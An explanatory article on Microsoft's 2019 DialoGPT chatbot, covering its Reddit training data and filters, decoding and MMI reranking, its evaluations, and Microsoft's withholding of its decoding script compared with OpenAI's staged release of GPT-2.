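# DialoGPT: Microsoft's 2019 Reddit-trained chatbot and its withheld decoding script

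## How DialoGPT was built from GPT-2 and Reddit threads

DialoGPT, short for "dialogue generative pre-trained transformer", is a language model for conversation. Given one or more turns of dialogue, it computes probabilities that a program can use to write the next reply. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *DialoGPT* in November 2019 as an extension of GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI had announced that February. The nine-author paper came out of a collaboration between Microsoft Research and Microsoft Dynamics 365 AI Research. It appeared in July 2020 in the system demonstrations track of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. Microsoft released the trained model and the training code but withheld the program it used to turn the probabilities into replies.

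### GPT-2 as a starting point

A language model is a program that gives the probability of each possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. After "the boiling point of", a decent model gives "water" a high probability and "Tuesday" a very low one. Decoding produces text by choosing tokens one after another from these probabilities. GPT-2, described by Radford, Wu and colleagues in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Frequent words tend to have their own token, while rare ones break into smaller pieces, down to single bytes if necessary. GPT-2 can therefore read any string, including misspellings and slang, which makes it convenient to train on internet chat. DialoGPT's vocabulary is the same size and was built the same way.

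Everything a model has learned is stored in its weights, many millions of numbers that normally start at random values. During training, a program runs the model over a large body of text, compares its prediction at each position with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on new data, starting from the weights of an already trained model. OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), gives the example of fine-tuning the model on Amazon reviews, which let users request a review with a given star rating and product category.

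Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web pages, totaling 40 gigabytes of text. They wanted pages that people had found worth reading, so they collected pages linked by Reddit users if the link had earned at least 3 karma (Reddit's points for other users' approval). Both models' training data therefore depended on Reddit, but DialoGPT learned from Reddit comments themselves rather than the pages users linked to.

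Earlier systems for open-ended conversation tended to contradict themselves, lose track of earlier turns and give bland replies. Zhang and colleagues expected GPT-2 to keep replies consistent with earlier turns because it is a transformer, a type of network in which each token can draw directly on all the tokens before it. GPT-2 could also already write fluent English, which was another reason to build a chatbot on it.

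GPT-2 was still an imperfect fit for conversation. Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (2019), the project's web page, attributes this to training on conventional written text, which is "often not representative how people interact". Unlike an article, which usually has one author with one purpose, a conversation has two participants whose goals may compete. A message also has many more acceptable replies than a sentence has acceptable translations, and people chat in abbreviations and broken grammar. Radford and colleagues had briefly considered dialogue as a source for a model to learn from, but decided it was too restrictive when the web held so much other text. Zhang and colleagues used both, starting from GPT-2's weights, which had been trained on general text, and then training on dialogue.

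### From comment trees to dialogues

A Reddit thread forms a tree, with an opening comment at the root and replies branching from it and from each other. Zhang and colleagues took comment chains from 2005 to 2017 and treated every path from root to leaf as a separate dialogue, so a thread with twenty leaves yields twenty dialogues with the same opening comment. Within a dialogue, the reply the model learns to produce is the "target" and everything before it is the "source".

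They then threw out every dialogue with any of these features:

1. a web address in the source or the target
2. a run of at least three repeated words in the target
3. a reply without a single one of the 50 most frequent English words ("the", "of", "a"), since it is probably in another language
4. square brackets or similar markers in the reply, which could be leftover markup
5. more than 200 words in source and target together
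6. offensive language in the target, found by matching phrases against a large blocklist

The researchers also excluded many subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, that they had identified as likely to contain offensive content. To reduce blandness, they removed dialogues in which 90 percent of the reply's three-word sequences had appeared more than 1,000 times. This rule removed about 1 percent of the data.

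An invented thread shows how the procedure works. Somebody opens with "Only an idiot buys a bread machine", and let us suppose that "idiot" is on the blocklist. One user replies "Mine paid for itself in a year", and a further user responds to that with a question about dough. Six other people reply directly to the opening comment, and nobody answers them. The tree has seven leaves, so it gives seven candidate dialogues:

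| Last comment on the path | Outcome |
|---|---|
| "What do you put in the dough?" | Kept, as a dialogue of three turns |
| A link to a kitchen shop | Removed: web address |
| "no no no" | Removed: repeated words |
| "Genau, Brot kaufen reicht völlig." | Removed: no frequent English word |
| "[deleted]" | Removed: square brackets |
| "You are the idiot here." | Removed: blocklist |
| "I don't know what you are talking about." | Removed: bland |

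The one surviving dialogue opens with the same word that got another path removed, because Zhang and colleagues applied the sixth filter only to the reply, not to the message it answers. One argument for this choice is that people will type rude things to a chatbot, and a model trained without rude messages would not have learned to answer them. But the data then also include replies that agree with an offensive message in clean words, which phrase matching cannot catch.

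Only the blocklist and the exclusion of certain subreddits were meant to catch offensive language. The other filters dealt with format, language, length and dullness, so a hateful comment in well-formed English could pass all of them.

After filtering, the dataset contained 147,116,725 dialogues with a total of 1.8 billion words. Microsoft also published a script in the project's code repository that rebuilds the dataset from public dumps of Reddit. The rebuilt version has 146,846,215 dialogues, under 0.2 percent fewer. According to the repository, it has 3.87 billion tokens in the sources and 2.14 billion in the targets (the replies), or roughly 26 and 15 per dialogue. The paper's total of 1.8 billion words probably covers only the replies, since it looks about right for them and too low for whole dialogues, but Zhang and colleagues don't break it down.

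The end date of 2017 left a mark. Among the sample exchanges in the repository is a question about who won the football World Cup in 2018, to which the model's reply was "Germany, I believe." (France won.)

### The training objective

For training, Zhang and colleagues joined all the turns of a dialogue into one long text and closed it with a special end-of-text token. After that the task is the same as GPT-2's, predicting the next token. Call the tokens of the joined text $x_1, \dots, x_N$. The first $m$ of them are the source $S$, and the rest, from $x_{m+1}$ to $x_N$, are the target $T$. The model learns the probability of the target given the source:

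$$p(T \mid S) = p(x_{m+1} \mid S) \times p(x_{m+2} \mid S, x_{m+1}) \times \cdots \times p(x_N \mid S, x_{m+1}, \dots, x_{N-1})$$

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the source and the reply's earlier tokens. Suppose the message asks whether the sun or the moon is bigger, and the reply in the data is "The sun". If the model gives "The" a probability of 0.4, "sun" 0.5 and the end-of-text token 0.9, the reply has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18. Training adjusts the weights to raise this probability. If the probability of "sun" rises to 0.8, that of the reply rises to about 0.29. Because the end-of-text token is part of the product, the model also learns where to stop.

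The product starts at $m+1$, and the source tokens appear only to the right of the bar, as context, so the model is never trained to write the opening comment of a thread. This helps explain the one-sided blocklist, since an insult in the opening message is part of the context the model learns to reply to, but not a reply it learns to imitate.

For a longer dialogue with turns $T_1, \dots, T_K$, the model learns $p(T_K, \dots, T_2|T_1)$, the product of the probabilities of each turn given all the turns before it. One dialogue of $K$ turns therefore provides $K-1$ source-target pairs. In the bread-machine thread, the model trains on "Mine paid for itself in a year" as a reply to the opening comment, and on the question about dough as a reply to both comments.

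A middle turn like that is both a reply and context, which complicates the filtering. The rebuilt dataset gives each utterance a weight of 0 or 1 (a multiplier, not a network weight). A turn weighted 0 could stay in the dialogue as context, but the model would not learn it as a reply. People who wanted to fine-tune DialoGPT on their own conversations had to work out the data layout. In the GitHub discussion *Tokens in multi-turn setting*, one of them described each dialogue as a separate training example, in which the last turn is the target and end-of-text tokens separate the earlier ones.

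### Sizes, hardware and the value of GPT-2's weights

Zhang and colleagues trained DialoGPT in three sizes, matching the three smaller versions of GPT-2. The largest GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion weights, has no DialoGPT counterpart. The sizes are usually labeled by their number of weights, or parameters, in millions.

| Size in the DialoGPT paper | OpenAI's corrected count for the same GPT-2 size | Layers | Numbers representing each token |
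|---|---|---|---|
| 117M | 124M | 12 | 768 |
| 345M | 355M | 24 | 1,024 |
| 762M | 774M | 36 | 1,280 |

The second column is there because the labels are confusing. OpenAI later admitted in its code repository that its original parameter counts "were wrong due to an error". It was using the corrected figures by August 2019, and they also appear in its report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019). The networks had not changed. Microsoft kept the old labels, so a "345M" DialoGPT and a "355M" GPT-2 are the same size.

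The researchers trained DialoGPT on 16 machines with Nvidia V100 graphics processors (GPUs). They trained each model until its predictions on held-out dialogues stopped improving, which took up to five passes over the data for the small and medium models and up to three for the large one. To save time, they grouped dialogues of similar length into the same batch. In the repository's benchmark on 50 million dialogues, about a third of the full set, one V100 took 118 hours to complete a pass and eight took 18 hours.

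Microsoft's researchers also trained each model size twice, once from random weights and once from GPT-2's weights, to measure how much starting from GPT-2 helped. They tested the models on 6,000 Reddit messages. One metric was NIST, which measures how much wording a generated reply shares with human replies and gives extra credit for informative words. When NIST counted sequences of up to two words, starting from GPT-2 raised the small model's score from 1.23 to 2.39, the medium model's from 2.51 to 3.00, and the large model's from 2.52 to 2.84. On BLEU, a simpler measure of overlap, the medium model barely improved, scoring 16.92 percent from random weights and 16.96 percent from GPT-2.

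Starting from GPT-2's weights helped the small model most. Zhang and colleagues judged the two larger models comparable whether trained from scratch or fine-tuned from GPT-2, most likely because 147 million dialogues are enough for networks of that size to learn both English and how people converse. Microsoft put both variants of all three sizes in the repository.

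## How the model produces a reply, and how well it did in tests

DialoGPT needs a separate program, the decoding script, to turn its probabilities into text. The same weights can produce dull, repetitive or fairly lively replies, depending on how the script selects words.

### From probabilities to text

A basic decoding script is short:

```
context = the conversation so far, with an end-of-text token after each turn
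reply = empty

repeat:
    probabilities = model(context + reply)    # one for each of 50,257 tokens
    token = choose(probabilities)
    if token is the end-of-text token: stop
    add token to the end of reply

print reply
```

The model runs once for each token, so a 15-token reply takes 16 runs, including one for the end-of-text token. Decoding scripts differ mostly in how they choose each token.

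Suppose the message is "How was the film?" and the model gives the following probabilities. The numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Reply so far | Probabilities of the next token |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | "I" 0.45, "Great" 0.30, "Too" 0.15, all other tokens together 0.10 |
| "I" | "liked" 0.40, "loved" 0.35, others 0.25 |
| "I liked" | "it" 0.90, others 0.10 |
| "I liked it" | end 0.80, others 0.20 |
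| "Great" | end 0.70, others 0.30 |
| "Too" | "long" 0.60, others 0.40 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Here it produces "I liked it", which has a probability of 0.45 × 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 0.13. "Great" is a more probable reply, at 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, but greedy decoding misses it because "I" is the more probable first token.

Beam search keeps several partial replies at each step. With a width of two, it keeps both "I" and "Great" after the first step. After the next step, it has "Great" as a finished reply at 0.21 and "I liked" as an unfinished one at 0.18. A reply's probability can only fall as it grows, so beam search chooses "Great". For the same reason, it favors short replies unless the script corrects for length. Zhang and colleagues used a width of ten, and on one of their test sets beam search cut the average length of the 345M model's replies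 from 16.9 to 14.2.

Top-K sampling draws the next token at random from the K most probable ones. With K = 3, the script keeps "I", "Great" and "Too", rescales their probabilities to 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and draws one, so about one run in six starts with "Too". The cutoff excludes the many unlikely tokens. If those tokens together held 10 percent of the probability at every step, a 15-token reply drawn without a cutoff would have a 79 percent chance of containing at least one of them.

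None of these methods works well in every case. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) compares them on longer passages and finds that aiming for the most probable text causes repetition and generic wording. In its example, beam search repeats itself, while top-K sampling drifts to an unrelated event. Zhang and colleagues used top-K sampling for the sample dialogues in their paper and picked the replies by hand from ten random samples, so the dialogues show the model at its best.

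### Bland replies and MMI reranking

A chatbot that looks for the most probable reply often produces "I don't know". Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, using an earlier kind of network trained on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. They ranked candidate replies to the question "How old are you?" by average log-probability, where values closer to zero mean a more probable reply. "I don't know" scored −0.79 and "Twenty-five" scored −1.64. Four stock phrases, including "Oh my god", made up 32 percent of the replies their standard model generated from subtitle data.

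When asked "How old are you?", people can give many different ages, so each one has a low probability, while "I don't know" fits almost any question. DialoGPT's training data had been filtered to reduce bland replies, but the model was still trained to maximize the probability of the reply given the message, so bland replies remained a problem.

Li and colleagues proposed choosing the reply that has the most to do with the message, as measured by mutual information. For a message $S$ and a reply $T$, the score is

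$$\log \frac{p(S,T)}{p(S)\,p(T)} = \log p(T \mid S) - \log p(T) = \log p(S \mid T) - \log p(S)$$

The middle expression subtracts a penalty for replies that are common after any message. The right-hand expression is equal to it by Bayes' rule and is easier to use, because $p(S)$ is the same for every candidate. The best reply is therefore the one with the highest $p(S \mid T)$, meaning the one from which the message is easiest to predict. MMI stands for maximum mutual information.

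A script can't build a reply token by token this way, because it can compute $p(S \mid T)$ only once the reply is complete. Li and colleagues therefore generated a list of candidates, then reranked them using a weighted mix of the forward score $p(T \mid S)$, the backward score $p(S \mid T)$ and the reply's length. They noted that this only works if the list is varied enough to contain something interesting.

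Zhang and colleagues drew 16 candidate replies from the 345M model by top-K sampling with K = 10. They then used a backward model, also 345M and fine-tuned from GPT-2, to score how probable the user's message was given each candidate, and chose the candidate with the highest score. Microsoft also published the backward model's weights.

Take the message "My dog ate my shoes", and suppose it makes up 1 in 10 million of all messages. With invented numbers, three of the 16 candidates might look like this:

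| Candidate | Probability after this message | Probability after any message | Backward score: probability of this message given the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | 2% | 2% | 1 in 10 million |
| "That's too bad." | 1% | 0.2% | 5 in 10 million |
| "Hide the other pair." | 0.1% | 0.001% | 100 in 10 million |

"I don't know" is the most probable reply but ranks last. It is no more common after this message than after others, so it doesn't help the backward model predict the message. "Hide the other pair" is more informative because it suggests that something has happened to a pair of items.

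The backward score favors replies that repeat the user's message, since nothing predicts a message better than the message itself. If the candidates had included "Your dog ate your shoes?", it would probably have beaten all three. Zhang and colleagues found this problem when they tried to train DialoGPT directly on the backward score by reinforcement learning. The model wrote replies, the backward model scored them, and training made replies with above-average scores more probable. The score on held-out data rose steadily, but the model ended up repeating the user's message.

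Zhang and colleagues had followed *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018), which uses a backward model to guide training. They reported that older recurrent networks (which read text one token at a time) had not collapsed into parroting when trained this way, and guessed that transformers are powerful enough to get trapped easily in poor solutions. But parroting is close to the best solution by the measure they were training on, so a stronger network may just have been better at finding it. Reranking limits the damage because it can only pick from 16 replies that were already plausible under the forward model.

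Some of the same researchers later built a different reranker, DialogRPT, which Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*. They trained it on 133 million pairs of human feedback data from Reddit to predict which of two replies would get more upvotes or follow-up comments. Microsoft recommended using it to improve DialoGPT's output.

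### Automatic scores above the human ones

Zhang and colleagues ran automatic tests on two sets of Reddit conversations. One came from the seventh Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC-7), a research competition in writing replies that draw on outside documents. This set has 2,208 items, each with five human replies as references and a sixth used as the "human" competitor. The other was the 6,000-message set from the comparison of starting weights, which also has several references per message.

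The baseline was PersonalityChat, an older Microsoft chatbot already available to customers through the Azure cloud service. It builds on the work of Li and colleagues and was trained on Twitter conversations. In the table, NIST and BLEU again count sequences of up to two words, and the last column is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of words generated.

| System | DSTC-7 NIST | DSTC-7 BLEU | Reddit NIST | Reddit BLEU | Reddit variety |
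|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalityChat | 0.19 | 10.44% | 0.78 | 11.22% | 18.8% |
| Winner of DSTC-7 | 2.51 | 14.35% | – | – | – |
| DialoGPT 345M | 2.80 | 14.16% | 3.00 | 16.96% | 26.3% |
| DialoGPT 345M, beam search | 2.92 | 19.18% | 3.40 | 21.76% | 48.7% |
| DialoGPT 345M, MMI | – | – | 3.28 | 15.68% | 45.6% |
| Human reply | 2.62 | 12.35% | 3.41 | 17.90% | 63.0% |

With beam search, DialoGPT beat the winner of DSTC-7 on both overlap measures without using the documents. It also beat the human replies on BLEU by a wide margin in both tests. Zhang and colleagues warned against concluding from this that the model converses better than people. Somebody who writes "I would like to report a break-in" could get a question about the address, a question about injuries or a promise to send a car, all good replies that share few words. A model trained to produce the most likely reply tends to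 produce one that partly resembles all the reference replies, whereas a real person gives just one of the possible replies, which may have little in common with the others.

Geometry shows how large this effect can be. If points scatter at random around a center, the average squared distance between two points is twice the average squared distance from a point to the center. A reply at the center would therefore look closer to the references than a typical human reply does, even if nobody would prefer it.

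BLEU can also overrate stock replies. The DSTC-7 organizers entered a dummy system that always answered "I don't know what you mean", and *Dialog System Technology Challenge 7* (2019) reports that such a system can be "surprisingly competitive" on automatic metrics. The organizers attributed this to scoring each reply against several references, and considered NIST more suitable in that case because it gives little credit for common phrases. DialoGPT with beam search still scored higher on NIST than the human replies at DSTC-7, but only matched them on the Reddit set.

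### What the judges preferred

For the human evaluation, Zhang and colleagues took 2,000 messages from the Reddit set and showed crowd workers two replies to each. Three judges per pair chose the more relevant reply, the more informative one and the one more likely to come from a human. Most comparisons therefore rest on 6,000 judgments per question. On human-likeness, the results were:

| Reply A | Reply B | Preferred A | No preference | Preferred B |
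|---|---|---|---|---|
| 345M | PersonalityChat | 76% | 4% | 20% |
| 345M | 345M, beam search | 54% | 6% | 40% |
| 345M | 762M | 47% | 5% | 47% |
| 345M | 345M, MMI | 41% | 5% | 54% |
| 345M | Human | 45% | 4% | 50% |
| 345M, MMI | Human | 50% | 4% | 46% |

Beam search had the best results on most of the automatic scores, but the judges preferred the plain 345M model on all three questions. MMI reranking lowered the BLEU score, but the judges clearly preferred its replies. Doubling the model's size made no detectable difference. The large win over PersonalityChat may be somewhat inflated. The researchers had used clear-cut examples of human and PersonalityChat replies to train the judges and catch spammers, and they suspected that this pushed the results toward the extremes.

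In the repository, Microsoft called DialoGPT's replies "comparable to human response quality" in a single-turn test. The paper's appendix describes the differences between the plain 345M model's replies and human replies as not statistically significant, but its table shows that this is true only for relevance, where the p-value is 0.055 and the usual threshold is 0.05. The p-value is 0.0001 for human-likeness and rounds to zero for informativeness. Human replies led by about five percentage points on both, a small difference but one very unlikely to be due to chance.

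The MMI version's lead over humans is less certain. The standard errors in the table are about what 6,000 independent judgments would give, but three judges rated each pair of replies, and they probably tended to agree. If they always agreed, the true standard errors would be about 1.7 times as large. On human-likeness, the human lead over the plain model would still be more than two standard errors, but the MMI version's lead over humans would shrink to about one and a half.

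Zhang and colleagues had not expected people to prefer MMI replies to human ones. They attributed the preference to the erratic quality of many of the human replies, which were Reddit comments and sometimes relied on memes the judges didn't know. One judge objected that "I was today years old when I realized this" did not sound human. The result is best read as showing that the model's individual replies were on par with those of a random Reddit commenter.

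### Longer conversations

In January 2020, two months after DialoGPT's release, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google tested it in full conversations against their own chatbot, Meena, which had 2.6 billion parameters (*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, 2020). Full conversations can reveal whether a chatbot contradicts itself in later turns, which judging single replies can't. People judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The researchers averaged the percentages of replies that met each criterion, because a bot that says "I don't know" to everything can do well on sense alone.

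DialoGPT's replies made sense 57 percent of the time and were specific 39 percent of the time, for an average of 48 percent. On the same average, humans scored 86 percent and the full version of Meena 79 percent. Because Microsoft had withheld its decoding script, the Google team used its own on the 762M model, with top-K sampling (K = 10) and no MMI reranking. Microsoft's judges had preferred a different setup, and a better decoder might have narrowed the gap.

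A test at Baidu suggests that MMI would not have helped. In *PLATO-2* (2020), Bao, He and colleagues had each chatbot talk to itself for ten utterances, starting from a set topic, and crowd workers rated the conversations from 0 to 2. The 345M DialoGPT scored 0.10 for humanness and 0.34 for engagingness. Baidu's own PLATO-2 model of similar size, also trained on Reddit comments, scored 1.16 and 1.30. Bao and colleagues blamed backward scoring, which makes conversations repetitive by favoring replies that overlap with what came before, a milder form of the parroting that Zhang and colleagues had seen in training.

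Baidu was testing a competitor, so its results should be read with some caution, but they include a useful comparison of DialoGPT's performance on two tasks. Its coherence scores were between 1.12 and 1.28 when it only had to write one reply to an existing conversation, but fell to 0.72 when it had to keep a conversation going. Blender, a larger chatbot in the same tests, showed no such drop. DialoGPT scored similarly in a later self-chat test in *PLATO-XL* (2021), with 0.79 for coherence and 0.22 for engagingness.

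DialoGPT did better with real users after some extra training. In *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9*, Mehri, Feng and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned it on human conversations about set topics and entered it as a baseline in the ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge. They recruited unpaid users through Facebook ads and had crowd workers rate the conversations. DialoGPT came sixth of 11 systems with 3.87 out of 5, ahead of a baseline that could look up facts (3.60) and behind two PLATO-2 entries (4.15 and 4.14). Its conversations were also shorter, averaging 8.75 turns against more than 12 for each of the top two systems.

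## What Microsoft withheld, and how that compared with OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

Microsoft published nearly everything for DialoGPT, including the weights of every model size, but withheld the decoding script, so Google's researchers had to use their own decoder to test the model. OpenAI had done roughly the opposite with GPT-2 in February 2019, publishing code for generating text but holding back the weights of its larger models.

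### Public and private parts

Microsoft put DialoGPT on GitHub under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change or sell the material. An early copy of the project's front page, Nexus Decode's *Large-Scale Pretraining for Dialogue*, shows what was there in November 2019. Comparing it with later copies gives this list:

| Part | Availability |
|---|---|
| Weights of the 117M, 345M and 762M models | Public from November 2019 |
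| Training code and data extraction code | Public from November 2019 |
| Backward model for MMI reranking | Public, but missing from the early copy's list of models |
| Test set of 6,000 Reddit messages | Public from July 2020 |
| Decoding script | By invitation only |
| Live demonstration with toxicity controls | By invitation only |

Microsoft wrote in the repository that it could not provide the decoding script "at this time" because the model could still produce "moderately toxic/inappropriate responses", even after the researchers had filtered the training data. It said it was working on a "controlled decoding method" to prevent toxic output, and asked readers to stay tuned for "the full release".

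Zhang and colleagues gave the same reason in a footnote to their paper, writing that "we are unable to release the generation code at this time." In another footnote, they mentioned the invitation-only demonstration, which combined toxicity controls with MMI reranking. They did not describe how the controls worked.

The DialoGPT paper ends by calling DialoGPT "fully open-sourced" and easy to deploy. That is a fair description of the language model, since anybody could download the weights and retrain them, but not of the complete chatbot. The replies that judges preferred to human ones came from the 345M model with a sampling program and a reranker, and Microsoft did not publish the program that ran them. Zhang and colleagues were more exact in their section on risks, where they described DialoGPT as "released as a model only" and left the decoder to the user.

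A controlled decoder can reduce offensive output without changing the weights. Suppose 5 of every 100 candidate replies are offensive, and a filter catches 4 of them without rejecting any harmless replies. One of the remaining 96 candidates is offensive, so the rate falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent. Like the blocklist used on the training data, a filter that checks only the reply would still miss "Yes, I agree" as an answer to a racist remark.

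### How other people replaced the script

DialoGPT has the same design and vocabulary as GPT-2, and Microsoft noted that the model's files load "exactly as" GPT-2's do in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used code library. Programs that generated text with GPT-2 therefore needed only small changes to work with DialoGPT, mainly adding an end-of-text token after each turn.

People began sharing decoders in the third issue on the repository's tracker and in a Reddit thread, apparently within weeks of the release. Microsoft began listing them on the repository's front page on January 6, 2020, and later extended the list. It includes notebooks that run on Google's free computing service, a script for conversations of several turns and a program for MMI reranking. With that program, outsiders had rebuilt the better-performing version of the chatbot as well as the basic one.

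One program on the list was *gpt2bot*, which connects DialoGPT to the messaging service Telegram and could also answer with animated GIFs. According to a copy of its documentation on GitHub, the decoder was inspired by an earlier Hugging Face script for GPT-2. The developer later made the bot fast enough to run without a GPU by making it check for the model's end-of-text token. The documentation includes Microsoft's warning about toxic replies and a suggestion that users could wait for the full release and then swap in Microsoft's decoder, but it doesn't mention a filter.

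On March 10, 2020, Microsoft announced that the three models were available through Hugging Face, where users could chat with them using "several lines of code". On the project's web page, Zhang and colleagues linked to Hugging Face's "10-line decoding script snippet". The snippet adds an end-of-text token to the user's message, joins it to the conversation so far and calls the library's general text-generation function. It contains no toxicity control. In a revised version of the DialoGPT paper, Zhang and colleagues link to the same Hugging Face page in one footnote but still write in another that they cannot release the generation code.

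After that, the missing script was hardly an obstacle. In a July 2020 discussion (GitHub, 2020), a user who asked about decoding was advised to take Hugging Face's script for GPT-2 and "change it a bit". Another user posted working code in August, after experimenting with how random to make the replies and how strongly to penalize repetition. By April 2021, Zhang and colleagues had a screenshot of *gpt2bot* on the project's own web page.

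Microsoft seems never to have published the controlled decoder. The repository's update list includes a test set, new ranking models, a version of DialoGPT that looks up documents, and repairs to the data pipeline, but no decoder with toxicity controls. The ranking models, DialogRPT, came out in September 2020 and were meant to predict popularity, not to block offensive replies. The code last changed in October 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In May 2025 the repository's front page still had the notice about work on controlled decoding, below a newer notice that Microsoft no longer maintained the project.

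### OpenAI's nine months with GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 with a paper, the smallest model (124M) and code for sampling text from it. It withheld the three larger models, the training code and the training data because it worried that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, such as fake news articles, spam or impersonations. OpenAI had no schedule at the time for releasing the rest, but it promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

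In May, OpenAI released the 355M model and announced its plan to publish the sizes one after another. It also released a collection of text written by its models and a basic detector, to help other researchers work on identifying machine-written text. Soon afterward, the engineer Adam King put up TalktoTransformer.com, where anybody could try the new model, and Hugging Face released a conversational demonstration. OpenAI published the 774M model in August and the full model on November 5. Microsoft dates the DialoGPT project, whose decoder it withheld, to November 1, four days earlier.

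In the meantime OpenAI gave four universities access to the larger models and asked them to study the risks:

- Cornell University surveyed people on how credible they found GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774M model 6.72 and the 355M model 6.07.
- The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at use by extremists, and found that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism.
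- The University of Oregon worked on measuring bias in the model's output.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether GPT-2's text remains detectable after somebody has fine-tuned the model on new material.

OpenAI's detector identified about 95 percent of the full GPT-2 model's output, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. By November, the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know about every attempt.

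In the Cornell scores, going from 355M to 774M parameters raised credibility by 0.65 points, and doubling the size again added only 0.19. Once the 774M model was public, the full model added little on this measure, so there was less reason to hold it back. OpenAI could make that comparison only because it had released the sizes separately and watched what happened in between. But nine months without visible misuse is weak evidence about a model that most people could not download for most of that time.

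Withholding the full GPT-2's weights also did not stop others from training a model of the same size. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released one, which they estimated cost about $50,000 in cloud computing.

### Two different bottlenecks

| | OpenAI and GPT-2 | Microsoft and DialoGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld at first | Larger models, training code, training data | Decoding script, demonstration with toxicity controls |
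| Feared harm | People deliberately using the model to deceive or abuse | The model itself giving offensive replies |
| Plan | From May 2019, larger sizes in stages | A controlled decoder, with no date |
| Research during the wait | Partner studies of misuse, bias and detection | Work on controlled decoding, with no published decoder |
| Cost of a replacement | About $50,000 | About ten lines of code |
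| Outcome | All sizes public within nine months | Script still unpublished in May 2025 |

OpenAI was worried about people who would misuse its model, and Microsoft about people who would chat with one. A propagandist who wants thousands of fake articles will put some effort into getting a capable model, so the weights are the part to withhold. Offensive replies mostly hurt somebody who is just chatting and may not know which model is behind the bot. It matters little to that person whether the bot's operator wrote the decoder or got it from Microsoft, but a filter on the replies would make a great deal of difference.

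Both companies also gave selected outsiders more access than the public had. OpenAI named its partner universities, said what they were studying, and published results. Microsoft's invitation was open-ended, and Zhang and colleagues did not name any invited users or report those users' findings.

### Arguments about withholding the script

The obvious objection to withholding the decoder is that decoders are generic. Offensive replies come from probabilities stored in the weights, which Microsoft had published. The withheld script may have had useful extras, but nobody needed it to generate replies, and OpenAI and Hugging Face had already published similar code for GPT-2.

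The weights would have been much harder to replace. Based on the benchmark figures in Microsoft's repository, training for five passes over the full dataset would take about eleven days on eight V100 GPUs. Even that estimate assumes Microsoft still published its training code and data pipeline. If it had withheld the weights too and offered only the hosted demonstration, it could have applied its toxicity controls to every conversation, since users of a hosted service can't remove a filter.

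Withholding the script may have made things slightly worse, because many people run whatever example code comes with a model. If Microsoft had released a decoder with toxicity controls as the standard example, some users would have removed the controls, but others would have left them in. Instead, Hugging Face's snippet, which had no such controls, became the standard example. How much this mattered depends on how well Microsoft's controls worked, and Microsoft published no test of them.

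Withholding the decoding script also made research harder to compare, because every outside test of DialoGPT, including Google's comparison with Meena, partly measured a decoder that Microsoft hadn't written.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that a major motive for the release was to let researchers study offensive and biased replies and find ways to reduce them. Those researchers need the weights because they may want to retrain the model, inspect its probabilities or try many decoding methods on the same message, and a hosted chatbot with a fixed filter allows none of this. They can also write a decoder without much trouble. This is a good reason to publish the weights, but it does little to explain why the script had to stay private.

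Responsibility is a better argument for withholding the script. Whoever assembles a chatbot from parts has to decide who will talk to it, what it may talk about and whether it needs a filter, and Microsoft did not know those decisions in advance. By leaving out the script, Microsoft signaled to developers that the chatbot was not ready for the public, when including it might have suggested otherwise. In the repository, Microsoft stressed that the toolkit held "only part of the modeling machinery" and disclaimed responsibility for what other people's systems generated.

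Some evidence suggests that the warning reached people. Microsoft Research's *News & features* lists an Adweek article headlined "Microsoft Warns Its Advanced Chatbot Might Say Offensive Things", and the documentation of *gpt2bot* repeated the warning. A plain statement about toxic replies might have worked as well, although a company is more likely to make the news by refusing to publish something than by adding a paragraph on risks. The developer of *gpt2bot* still built a bot for a public messaging service, so knowing about the problem did not necessarily lead people to add a filter.

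Microsoft also had a reputation to protect. In March 2016 it had launched Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. UC San Diego's *Cleaning up Online Bots' Act* (2022) recounts that in less than 24 hours Tay was repeating racist and misogynist statements that users had tweeted at it. Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". A successor called Zo, launched in late 2016, ended in 2019, the year of DialoGPT's release, after controversial remarks about religion, according to Neowin's *Microsoft just can't seem to get AI chatbots right*.

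Zhang and colleagues do not mention Tay in their paper, so it offers no direct evidence that Microsoft withheld the script because of Tay. The technical problem was also different. Tay picked up abuse from its users while it was running, whereas DialoGPT's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so its users can provoke an offensive reply but cannot teach the model to give one to the next person. Either kind of chatbot can still embarrass a company by insulting people under its name. Withholding the script made it less likely that Microsoft would be operating such a chatbot, even if it did not reduce the number of offensive replies.

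On balance, the case against withholding the script seems stronger. The script was too easy to replace for its absence to protect the public, and Microsoft was pointing people to replacements within about two months. Withholding it did attach a warning to the model and make clear that other developers were responsible for their own bots. Publishing the script with the toxicity controls switched on, along with a frank account of what they missed, would probably have done both and given careful developers something to build on.

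### Later work on release in parts

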